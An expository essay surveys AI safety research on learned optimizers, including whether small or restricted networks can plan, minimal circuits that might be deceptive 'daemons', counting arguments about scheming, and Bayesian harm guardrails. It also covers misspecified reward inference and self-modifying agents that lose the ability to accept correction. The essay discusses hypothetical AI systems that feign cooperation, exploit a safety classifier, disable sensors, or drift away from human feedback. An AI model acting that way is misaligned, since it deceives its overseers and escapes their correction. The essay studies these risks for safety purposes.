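*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A chess program that looks ahead through possible moves is an optimizer. A bottle cap isn't, even though it keeps water in the bottle, because its designer did the searching. A trained network can also work well without searching, but training could produce one that runs its own search. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, and a plainer name is a learned optimizer.

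A learned optimizer's objective comes from training rather than from a programmer. Training keeps any objective that leads to good results on the training tasks, and several may do so equally well. Suppose an agent learns to find the door in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward. In a new maze with a blue door and some red furniture, an agent with the second objective will navigate skilfully to the furniture instead of the door.

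Under this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal workings. A table listing a chess program's move in every possible position would compute the same function as the program without searching. Strictly speaking, then, the absence of a learned optimizer is a property of the procedures an architecture uses to compute its functions, not of the hypothesis class, which is just the set of those functions.

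### Capacity and algorithmic range

Hubinger and colleagues expect a model's capacity to affect whether a learned optimizer appears. The more algorithms an architecture can implement, the more likely it is that some of them perform search and that training can reach one through small improvements. Memory also makes a learned optimizer more likely, because search has to store intermediate results. By that reasoning, a chain of thought should also make search easier to learn.

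Training also needs a reason to favour search, and varied tasks may supply one. In a toy model from the same paper, training has a budget of P bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies. There are N kinds of situation, and each needs its own policy. An internal search that contributes x bits in every situation costs f(x) of the budget, and training divides the rest among the N situations. Each situation then gets

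(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) = √x. With two situations, the best x is 1, which adds almost nothing to the roughly 5,000 bits that each situation gets from direct tuning. With 200 situations, direct tuning alone would give each one only 50 bits, whereas putting all 10,000 bits into search gives each one 100. The model is very rough, because a good search needs knowledge of its situations and so probably needs more bits as N grows, and because in practice one policy often works in many situations.

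*Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of the argument, used the term "algorithmic range" instead of capacity to describe how extensive a set of algorithms training can find. A reader asked whether this was just the size of the hypothesis class. A commenter in the same thread suggested that it wasn't, because a model that learns a separate answer for every input has high capacity but a low algorithmic range. Hubinger and colleagues replied that they cared more about the kinds of general procedure a model can learn than about its number of layers, but that the two ideas were "basically the same thing". They changed the term in the paper to "model capacity".

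Limiting the number of functions in a hypothesis class is different from limiting the kinds of procedure its members can run. A table with one entry for each 20-bit input can represent any yes-or-no rule for those inputs, so its hypothesis class is as large as possible, but it only ever looks up the right entry. The paper says that such a model will never be a mesa-optimizer. A class of 1,000 chess programs that differ only in how they score positions is tiny by comparison, yet every program in it is an optimizer.

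A low algorithmic range doesn't exclude harmful functions either, since the table's class includes a complete record of a hostile planner's answers. But it does make such functions less likely to arise from training. Because training sets each entry separately, the table is extremely unlikely to contain a competent plan, whether harmful or useful, for a situation that wasn't in the training data.

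### Networks too small to plan

The case for restriction is strong for a very small network. An insulin pump controller with three inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output has 51 parameters, which take up 102 bytes at 16 bits each. It receives no information about the hospital, keeps no record from one hour to the next, and outputs a single rate. No setting of those parameters makes it plan to deceive the nurses, so training can't produce that behavior, however badly the developers choose the data or the objective.

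In principle, the same argument extends to larger networks. If every dangerous planner takes at least K bits to describe, a class whose members all take fewer than K bits contains no dangerous planner. But nobody knows what K is. A program that searches every sequence of moves and keeps the best one takes only a few lines. Most of the K bits would have to describe the world, including how people and computers respond to the planner's actions.

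A size limit probably can't keep learned goal-seeking out of a useful network. A model that answers email or writes software needs much of the same knowledge about people and computers that goal-seeking would use, and a network with room for that knowledge probably also has room for a short search procedure. A limit low enough to exclude the knowledge would also exclude most of what people want from the model.

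Hubinger and colleagues suggest another link between usefulness and search. People often pursue goals, so a model that predicts people may need machinery for reasoning about goals, which it could then use to pursue goals of its own. One forum reader doubted this, noting that being able to reason about photosynthesis doesn't enable a system to photosynthesise. Arithmetic is a closer comparison because understanding its rules helps in doing it, but understanding and doing arithmetic may still use different machinery.

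A size limit can also make a network more likely to learn search. If a small network has to perform well on a complicated task, training will favour compact policies, and a search can be very compact. For a long enough maze, a general method for solving mazes takes less space to describe than the list of correct turns. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training might then produce a general maze-solver even if it used only one maze.

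"Risks from Learned Optimization" suggests restricting the tasks rather than the hypothesis class, for example by building many narrow services instead of one general system. It also suggests having programmers write the search, as they did for the best chess and Go programs of the time, so that the network has less need to learn its own. In this version, though, the network still learns the objective for that search, and limiting the network's size doesn't limit how much the whole system searches.

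### A game that seems to require search

A critic in the same forum discussion argued that a large enough collection of learned rules of thumb could reach any level of performance on realistic tasks. The critic suspected that if a network did learn something like a tree search, a larger one trained the same way would no longer use it. That would reverse the expected link between capacity and search, because small networks would have to search while large ones could memorise.

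Another reader replied with a game based on SHA-256, a standard function that turns any text into 256 bits that look random. The one-player version starts with a random string. On each turn, the player adds "A" or "B" to the string, and the game replaces the result with its SHA-256 value. The player wins if the string's first bit is 1 after ten turns.

There are 1,024 sequences of moves, and about half of them win. As far as anyone knows, SHA-256 has no pattern that a rule of thumb could exploit, so a player who doesn't compute it wins half the time. A player who makes nine arbitrary moves and then tests both options for the tenth wins about three quarters of the time. Checking all 1,024 sequences takes 2,046 uses of the function and makes a win practically certain. If the starting string has 256 random bits, a table would be too large to store because it would have to cover 2^256 possible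 games.

The critic accepted the example and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, without yet knowing how to define them. Most tasks have far more exploitable structure than this game. But the game shows that a restriction can remove an ability along with the optimizer, since a network too small to compute SHA-256 can't learn the search or play well.

This optimizer is also harmless, since it only searches through sequences of As and Bs. Route planners and many other ordinary programs search without endangering anyone. Excluding all learned search would therefore rule out much more than safety requires. A better target would be search over actions in the world with a harmful objective, but nobody has defined that precisely enough to prove that a class excludes it. Hubinger and colleagues say that even "optimizer" has no general and precise definition.

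### Penalties on running time

Developers could try to make learned optimizers less likely instead of excluding them. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on program length to favour search, because search is compact, and a penalty on running time to discourage it. A search repeats its computation for every input, whereas for a network of learned rules, most of that computation happened during training.

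Such a penalty is a soft preference, so training can still produce a search if searching improves performance enough. The penalty also has no effect inside a standard transformer's single pass, which takes the same number of operations whatever the weights are. It could matter for models that write chains of thought of varying length.

In *Open question*, Christiano (2018) considered an extreme version in which training selects only for efficiency. He asked whether the smallest circuit of logic gates that solves some problem can be a "daemon", his word for a system that solves the problem only because doing so serves a goal of its own.

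Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit for a task can't be a daemon, meaning a learned goal-seeker. Suppose a daemon predicts someone's behaviour, and part of its circuit computes whether it should currently predict well. As long as the daemon is cooperating, the answer is yes. Replacing that part with a fixed "yes" gives a smaller circuit that predicts just as well and can never stop cooperating, so the original circuit wasn't the smallest.

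If someone proved that the smallest circuit that does a task is never a daemon, a size limit could in theory give a real guarantee. The designer would set the limit at the size of that circuit, so any circuit in the class that did the task would be a smallest one, and therefore not a daemon. In practice, finding that size is usually intractable.

Turning the intuition into a proof is also difficult. The part of a daemon that decides whether to cooperate may be so entangled with the rest that no efficient procedure can find and remove it. The same obfuscation problem defeats attempts to find backdoors in general circuits. A proof therefore can't rely on an efficient method for shrinking any given daemon. Christiano thought the question had little direct importance, because almost all realistic training strongly favours simple programs, but that working on it could produce useful concepts.

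### A conditional counterexample

Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argued that even the smallest circuit for a task might be deceptive, because some tasks are themselves machine learning problems. For example, the circuit might have to label a new picture, given a set of labelled ones. With enough different problems of this kind, a table of answers becomes too large, and the smallest circuit might be one that trains a model on the labelled pictures and runs it.

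Hubinger's result rests on two premises:

- There is a set of tasks for which the smallest circuit with a given average score searches for a good policy and then runs it.
- On at least one of these tasks, the policy it finds is deceptive.

If both are true, there is a single task whose smallest circuit behaves deceptively. To prove this, Hubinger merges the set into one large task that begins with a random choice among its members. A circuit's score on the merged task equals its average score on the set, so the same circuit is smallest for both. Whenever the problematic task is chosen, the circuit still finds and runs the deceptive policy. Selecting for a small circuit doesn't make that circuit select small models, so the model it finds may lack any safety that comes from being smallest.

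One reader observed that the merging step would work for any property, not just deception. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on its premises. Another reader doubted the first premise, arguing that a pressure strong enough to remove deceptive reasoning should also remove the search and leave the right policy in its place. Hubinger replied with the example of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. With enough such functions, stored answers would have trouble competing with a general method that moves downhill. The reader agreed that a table of stored answers wouldn't work for an unlimited set of inputs, but still expected direct rules to beat learning. Hubinger's examples make the premises plausible without proving them, so the argument doesn't settle Christiano's question. If the argument is right, a penalty on running time can't be a complete solution, though Hubinger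 allowed that it might be part of one.

### Counting goals

On a rival view, what the class contains matters much less than which functions training reaches. This view has been central to a dispute about "scheming", in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. According to *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), the disputed reasoning is that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Applied to scheming, the argument is that almost any long-term goal could lead a system to behave well in training as a tactic, but few goals would make it behave well sincerely, so training should tend to produce schemers.

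Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit those 992 problems perfectly. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers nearly everywhere else, yet the network generalised to new problems.

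The class includes functions that fit the training data but do badly on new data. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on data outside the training set. The resulting networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53 percent on new data, where guessing would score 50. Ordinary training produced a network that scored 98.5 percent, even though many of the bad networks had similar weights.

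Several replies to the essay raise a good objection to counting functions. They argue that one should count programs or settings of the weights instead, because many more of them produce a simple function than a complex one. If programs are 100 bits long, a function that needs only 20 of those bits leaves 80 free, so 2^80 programs compute it. Only 2^40 programs compute a function that needs 60 bits. By this count, far more programs can easily compute addition than a patternless table, and the counting argument no longer implies that networks fail to generalise.

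The disagreement is then about whether scheming is simple. According to one reply, it is, because a scheming program can fill in its goal with arbitrary bits, whereas a helpful program has to specify helpfulness. Deception takes extra computation, though, according to the same reply, since the system has to keep track of both the truth and the story it is telling. Belrose and Pope similarly argue that scheming requires chains of reasoning that are hard to fit into a shallow network. Limits on serial computation might therefore make scheming less likely even where they don't rule it out.

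Belrose and Pope also question whether an internal objective would become the goal of the whole system. They imagine a hospital planner that generates many treatment plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, the planner would exploit the classifier's mistakes rather than plot against the hospital's management. For instance, it might tell staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. Such a system is less likely to scheme, but patients who needed surgery would still come to harm.

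They conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Their evidence is much too weak to support that figure. It shows that training usually finds functions that work on similar data, but a schemer would do well on such data too. An experiment mentioned in the replies is more relevant because it involves a learned goal. An agent trained to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level learned to go right instead. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes corrected this. That is encouraging, but the agent couldn't hide a goal on purpose.

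### The share of dangerous predictors

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) take the risk more seriously in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, citing growing evidence of deceptive and self-preserving behaviour in AI systems. They suspect that this behaviour comes from imitating human text and from rewarding outputs for their effects on people, and they propose training a "Predictor" in a way that avoids both. Its training data records most text as a claim that somebody made, so that the Predictor treats expressions of goals as facts to explain. Training rewards the Predictor for matching the probabilities that a fixed dataset supports, and never for what happens after anyone uses its predictions.

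A guardrail then withholds any prediction whose release would raise the odds of a specified harm too much, but it relies on the Predictor's own estimates of harm. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would still raise the odds of harm above a set limit, compared with never answering.

The class contains dangerous Predictors, so the paper offers no class-wide guarantee. Instead, it bounds the probability that training produces one. It sorts all Predictors into narrow bands according to their training loss, which measures how far they are from the ideal probabilities. Two quantities determine the bound:

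- R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the weights are random, before training.
- C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band.

At every step of training,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R.

After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C × R. The overall probability is a weighted average of these shares, so it is also at most C × R. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If C is a billion, the bound is 1, so it provides no guarantee.

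The guarantee therefore depends on whether R and C are small, which Bengio and colleagues argue but do not prove. They consider harms that require many coordinated errors. In their example, harm occurs only if a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot misjudges 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If one Predictor in 100 made each error, and the errors were independent, the share of Predictors making all 10,000 errors would be 10^−20,000.

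Bengio and colleagues stress that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Independence would fail for a learned optimizer, because one mechanism could cause all the errors. Suppose it takes 100 bits of the weights to encode the rule "rate everything this chatbot writes as safe". The share of Predictors with that rule would then be about 2^−100, or 10^−30. This is still tiny, but training often finds rarer solutions. Random guessing among ten categories would label 100 pictures correctly with probability 10^−100, and trained networks do so easily. The comparison isn't exact, since C concerns only Predictors with similar losses, but it shows why a small R isn't enough.

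An appendix gives a geometric reason to expect R to be small. If a Predictor's errors form an arrow pointing in a random direction in a 1,000-dimensional space, and only ten dimensions matter for the harm, those ten account for 1 percent of the arrow's squared length on average. The chance that they account for 10 percent or more is below 10^−31. But real errors needn't point in random directions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the argument can fail if harmful errors lie along directions in which the loss barely changes, because very many Predictors may lie there.

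They expect C to be small because nothing in the training signal indicates which Predictors are dangerous. Training could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident, for example if they shared some feature that makes the loss fall faster. In practice, researchers can't compute C or R directly. They could search for dangerous Predictors within a band. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

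The wider safety argument also requires the ideal probabilities to be safe behind the guardrail over the whole period of use, since many releases that are acceptable one at a time could add up to a serious risk. The dataset and starting assumptions must be neutral, so that nobody has built a harmful aim into the target. The argument doesn't cover misuse, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or models trained by reinforcement learning to bring about particular outcomes in the world.

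## Can a class be too narrow to be safe?

A class can be too narrow to be safe. A restriction that removes harmful functions can also remove the only safe one, and training will then select an unsafe one. Statisticians call a class misspecified, or say that realizability fails, when it doesn't contain the true function. Misspecification is dangerous when the class lacks the function needed to recognise a hazard.

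### A straight line fitted to a curved risk

Suppose a monitor beside the insulin pump estimates the risk to the patient from blood sugar. Let x run from −1 (dangerously low) through 0 (ideal) to 1 (dangerously high), and let the true risk be x². The designers allow only straight lines, a + bx, because lines are easy to check. If all readings are equally likely, the line with the smallest average squared error is flat, because the risk is the same on both sides of 0, and its height is the average of x², which is 1/3.

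The monitor therefore reports a risk of 1/3 for every reading. This estimate is 1/3 too high at the ideal level and 2/3 too low at the two dangerous ends, where the error is largest. An alarm set to an estimated risk of 1/2 will never go off, although the true risk exceeds 1/2 for 29 percent of readings. More data won't help, because the learner has already found the best line. If the designers instead choose the line with the smallest worst-case error, they get a constant 1/2, which is still wrong by 1/2 at both ends.

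A richer class can do even worse where it matters. Suppose the designers allow every function that never decreases as blood sugar rises, because that restriction made the pump's controller safer. The best of these functions is flat at 1/4 up to x = 1/2 and equals x² after that. The average squared error falls from 0.089 to 0.056, but at the low end the estimate is 1/4 when the true risk is 1, a bigger error than the line's. The restriction protects the patient in the controller because the insulin dose should rise with blood sugar, but it is dangerous in the monitor because the risk is also high when blood sugar is low. Adding a single term, cx², to the straight lines would make the class include the true function, and three exact readings would then identify it.

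### The Bayesian harm bound

The guardrail in the previous section relies on predictions of harm. In the earlier paper *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) worked out conditions under which such predictions put an upper limit on the actual risk. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories of the world that fit the evidence equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which, so a majority vote could overrule that member. If the committee instead acts on the highest estimate of harm from any member, the true probability of harm can't exceed that estimate.

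Real theories aren't equally plausible, so the system gives each theory i a prior weight P(i) before it sees any data. After the observations Z, each theory's posterior weight is proportional to its prior weight times the probability it assigned to Z. The system ranks the theories by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. It blocks an action if the probability of harm is above a threshold under any of the theories it kept.

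The guarantee doesn't require independent observations, which matters because an agent's actions affect what it sees next. Call the true theory i\*. If P(i\*) > 0 and α < δP(i\*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every proposed action x,

P(harm | x, Z, i\*) ≤ the largest P(harm | x, Z, i) among the theories the system has kept.

The proof shows that the true theory is unlikely ever to lose nearly all its weight. If the data really come from i\*, the quantity 1/P(i\* | Z) doesn't rise on average from one observation to the next. A positive quantity with this property has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δP(i\*), which is more than α. In that case the system always keeps the true theory, because it keeps every theory with a weight of at least α.

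The condition on α is strict. If the true theory's prior weight, P(i\*), is one in a million and the designers accept a δ of 1 percent, α must be below one in 100 million. Any theory with that much posterior weight can then block an action. Designers also can't check that α is small enough, because they don't know P(i\*).

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a game with ten possible actions. A hidden list of ten 0s and 1s determines the average reward of each action, and a reward above a set level causes an explosion that ends the game. All 1,024 possible lists start with equal weight, so the theorem's guarantee applies only if α is below 1/1,024. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which prevented most explosions but also kept rewards low. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions, and explosions were frequent.

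### When the true theory is missing

In that experiment, the true list was always among the 1,024 candidates. Suppose instead that a class contains only two theories, which put the probability that an action does harm at 1 percent and 3 percent, and that the true probability is 40 percent. A guardrail that blocks anything above 5 percent would allow the action, because both estimates are below that threshold. Lowering α can't help, since the guardrail would allow the action even if it kept both theories. The theorem doesn't apply, because the true theory has no prior weight.

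This system becomes more confident with experience, but no safer. Suppose it takes the action ten times and causes harm four times. Each harm multiplies the odds in favour of the 3 percent theory by 3, and each harmless outcome multiplies them by 0.97/0.99. If the two theories started with equal weight, the system then assigns the 3 percent theory a probability of 98.6 percent, and it still allows the action.

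With independent observations, the posterior weight moves to the theories in the class that are closest to the truth. Closeness depends on the whole range of observations, so the closest theory may still be badly wrong about a rare harm. The weight may also never settle. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and two theories that are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions, for instance by putting the chance of heads at 60 and 40 percent. Each head multiplies the odds of the 60 percent theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. A surplus of 12 heads puts 99 percent of the weight on the 60 percent theory, and a surplus of 12 tails puts as much on the 40 percent theory. Both surpluses will keep recurring as long as the tosses continue.

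The missing theory may also concern how the system learns about harm. "Harm occurred" and "the sensors recorded harm" lead to the same predictions while the sensors work, so data from working sensors can't distinguish them. If the class contains both theories and α is small enough, the guardrail can block an action that would disable the sensors. If the class contains only the theory about recorded harm, the guardrail would count disabling the sensors as a way to prevent harm.

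More computing power doesn't fix a class that is too narrow. It can bring a system's estimates closer to the true posterior, as Bengio points out in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, but the true posterior still gives no weight to a theory outside the class.

### Inferring goals with the wrong model of a person

Designers often can't write down what people want, so they may try to have the system infer it. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function, a numerical score for what happens, that would explain a person's behaviour. It uses a behavioural model f, which maps each possible reward function to behaviour. If the person's true reward function is R\* and the person acts according to g, the learner observes g(R\*) and returns an R_h such that f(R_h) = g(R\*). When f and g differ, R_h can differ from R\* even though it fits the behaviour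 perfectly.

*Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person on a grid who looks at most four steps ahead and walks to a small reward because a larger one is farther away than that. A learner that assumes nearly rational planning infers that the small reward is almost as good as the large one. In the paper's experiments, using the wrong behavioural model harmed reward inference far more than the irrationality itself did.

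Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much error the standard models of human behaviour can tolerate. A model in which people always act optimally tolerates none. The Boltzmann model, in which people choose better actions more often but sometimes choose worse ones, tolerates much more, and still identifies the best behaviour if the real person has some chance of taking every action and takes the best actions most often. But no standard model guarantees even this if the learner is wrong about the effects of actions or about the person's discount rate (how much a reward counts when it comes one step later).

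In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate asked how large an error misspecification can cause. On their scale, the distance between two reward functions is 0 if they rank all possible behaviours the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. They proved that if the discount rate is even slightly wrong, the standard models can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward function and the true one.

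In a version of their example, a traveller can go directly to a destination, which is worth 1, or take a detour in two stages. The traveller, whose discount rate is 0.90, goes directly. The learner assumes a rate of 0.91. One reward function that fits the traveller's choice gives 910 for the first stage of the detour and −1,000 for the second. At the assumed rate, the detour is worth 910 − 0.91 × 1,000 = 0, so this reward function correctly predicts the direct route. At the true rate, the detour is worth 910 − 900 = 10, so a planner that used the same reward function with the correct rate would take the detour.

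The numbers look contrived because two huge rewards almost cancel, and the theorem does concern the worst case. Restricting the class can help here, since Skalse and Abate note that if only a single step can carry a reward, a wrong discount rate no longer changes which behaviour is best. But the true reward function must then be in the smaller class, which excludes even a traveller who dislikes the journey and likes the destination, because that takes rewards at more than one step.

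Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also prove that a tiny bias, chosen by an adversary, can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. But they show that under a condition called strong log-concavity, with constant c,

expected squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/c) × average error in the behavioural model.

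Under this condition, halving the model's error halves the bound. In grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, with both simulated and real human behaviour, small errors in the model didn't lead to large errors in the reward.

Skalse and Abate object that squared error is a poor guide to safety, because a reward function with tiny values and its negative differ little in squared error but reward opposite behaviour. They also question the assumption that exactly one reward function fits best. Hong and colleagues' result is a good reason to improve models of people, but it is a guarantee only for people whose behaviour is known to meet the condition, and the condition fails in a simple navigation problem in their paper.

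*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has another positive result, for cases where a slightly different reward function would fully explain the person's behaviour. In those cases, the learned reward function works in new environments about as well as the person does. This covers someone who is slightly mistaken about the task, but there may be no such reward function for someone who plans only four steps ahead.

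Language models have a similar problem, because developers often train them with a reward model fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers. The standard version, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score r and assumes that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that a model that gives each answer a single score can't represent cyclic preferences, which arise when different qualities decide different comparisons. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70 percent of the time, the best fit gives all three answers the same score. The best fit can also rank answers in the wrong order. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four answers in which people prefer the first pair to the second, as measured by average log-odds, but the best-fitting scores are higher on average for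 the second pair.

### Learners that edit their own class

A class that is wide enough at first can become too narrow if the learner can change it. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that a self-modifying agent may drop concepts that no longer help its performance but that a later correction would need. Suppose a boiler controller can represent rules that shut off the boiler when pressure is too high or too low. For years the logs contain no low readings, so the controller simplifies itself to rules that only shut off above some threshold, which do equally well and take less memory. Then an engineer labels 2 bar as dangerous. Any threshold low enough to cover 2 bar also covers every higher pressure, so the controller must either ignore the correction or stop heating.

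Wang and colleagues call a system teachable if it can still learn from new human information after any edits it is allowed to make. The boiler controller gave the same answers on the logs before and after its edit, so tests of current behaviour can miss a loss of teachability. An agent can also lose teachability without any motive to resist correction, if it gradually reduces the weight its learning rule gives to human feedback.

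Their experiment provides only weak support. They trained a small classifier past a set limit, and its accuracy barely changed, from 91.7 to 91.5 percent. The gain from a fixed batch of corrections fell from 0.0050 to 0.0044, but this difference is much smaller than the spread in either figure. The hypothesis class also stayed the same, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a learner drops hypotheses.

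*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025), an earlier theory paper by the same group, describes the opposite danger. An agent that accepts every edit with an immediate benefit may widen its hypothesis class without limit. It could then memorise each correction as an isolated exception and learn nothing general from it. A teachable system therefore needs a class that contains the corrected behaviour but is small enough that a limited number of corrections can identify that behaviour.

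Wang and colleagues propose requiring each edit to preserve teachability as well as performance, using a check that the agent cannot alter. Auditors could also apply a fixed batch of corrections and test whether the system generalises from them. Such tests cover only the corrections that auditors think of, and the boiler's auditors may not think of low pressure either.

### Widening the class

Designers can fix a missing hypothesis by adding it. If the guardrail also considered and kept a theory that predicts a 40 percent chance of harm, it would block the action. But designers have to add theories without knowing which one is true. If n theories share the prior weight equally, α must be below δ/n, so adding more theories lets ones with very little support block actions. Some of these will never lose their weight, because a theory can fit all the data so far and still predict disaster from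 any action nobody has tried.

Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless actions. They also hope to derive bounds from partial explanations, so that no single theory has to describe the whole world correctly.

When a system infers people's goals from their behaviour, a wider hypothesis class can make those goals ambiguous. A person who maximises a reward function R behaves exactly like one who minimises −R, so a learner that allows every model of how goals lead to behaviour can't tell whether people want an outcome or are trying to avoid it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review attempts to learn this behavioural model from data. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that a learner that prefers simple explanations can't reliably learn both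 the model and the reward function from a single stream of behaviour.

Adding specific knowledge about people is more promising. Researchers have built models of people who are sensitive to risk or who discount the future unevenly. Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that reducing misspecification reduced the error in the inferred reward. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that a person's way of acting stays fixed, an assumption that is wrong for anyone still learning a task.

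### Signs that the class is wrong

Abstention protects less well against misspecification. The boiler controller described earlier calls an operator when the threshold rules that fit its logs give different answers. If a reading of 1 bar means a leak, all those rules wrongly keep the boiler running, so the controller doesn't call the operator. The theories that predict 1 and 3 percent harm likewise imply that the action is acceptable.

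Comparing predictions with outcomes is a more direct test. If an action did harm 3 percent of the time, the chance of four or more harms in ten attempts would be about one in 6,800. That result is strong evidence against both theories, even though the posterior assigns one of them a probability of 98.6 percent. A system could stop and call for help whenever its best theory fits this badly. But here the warning comes only after four harms, so it can't prevent a harm that can happen only once. For such a harm, the test would have to use harmless observations, and a theory can predict those perfectly while being wrong about the harm.

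*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) offers a check for goal inference that doesn't require anyone to be harmed. Medical records often leave out things the doctor saw, so a good decision can look like a poor one. The method finds the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the doctor's decisions look optimal. If that change is large, the record or the model of the doctor probably lacks something important. A small change is less informative, because a wrong reward function can explain behaviour perfectly, as it did for the traveller.
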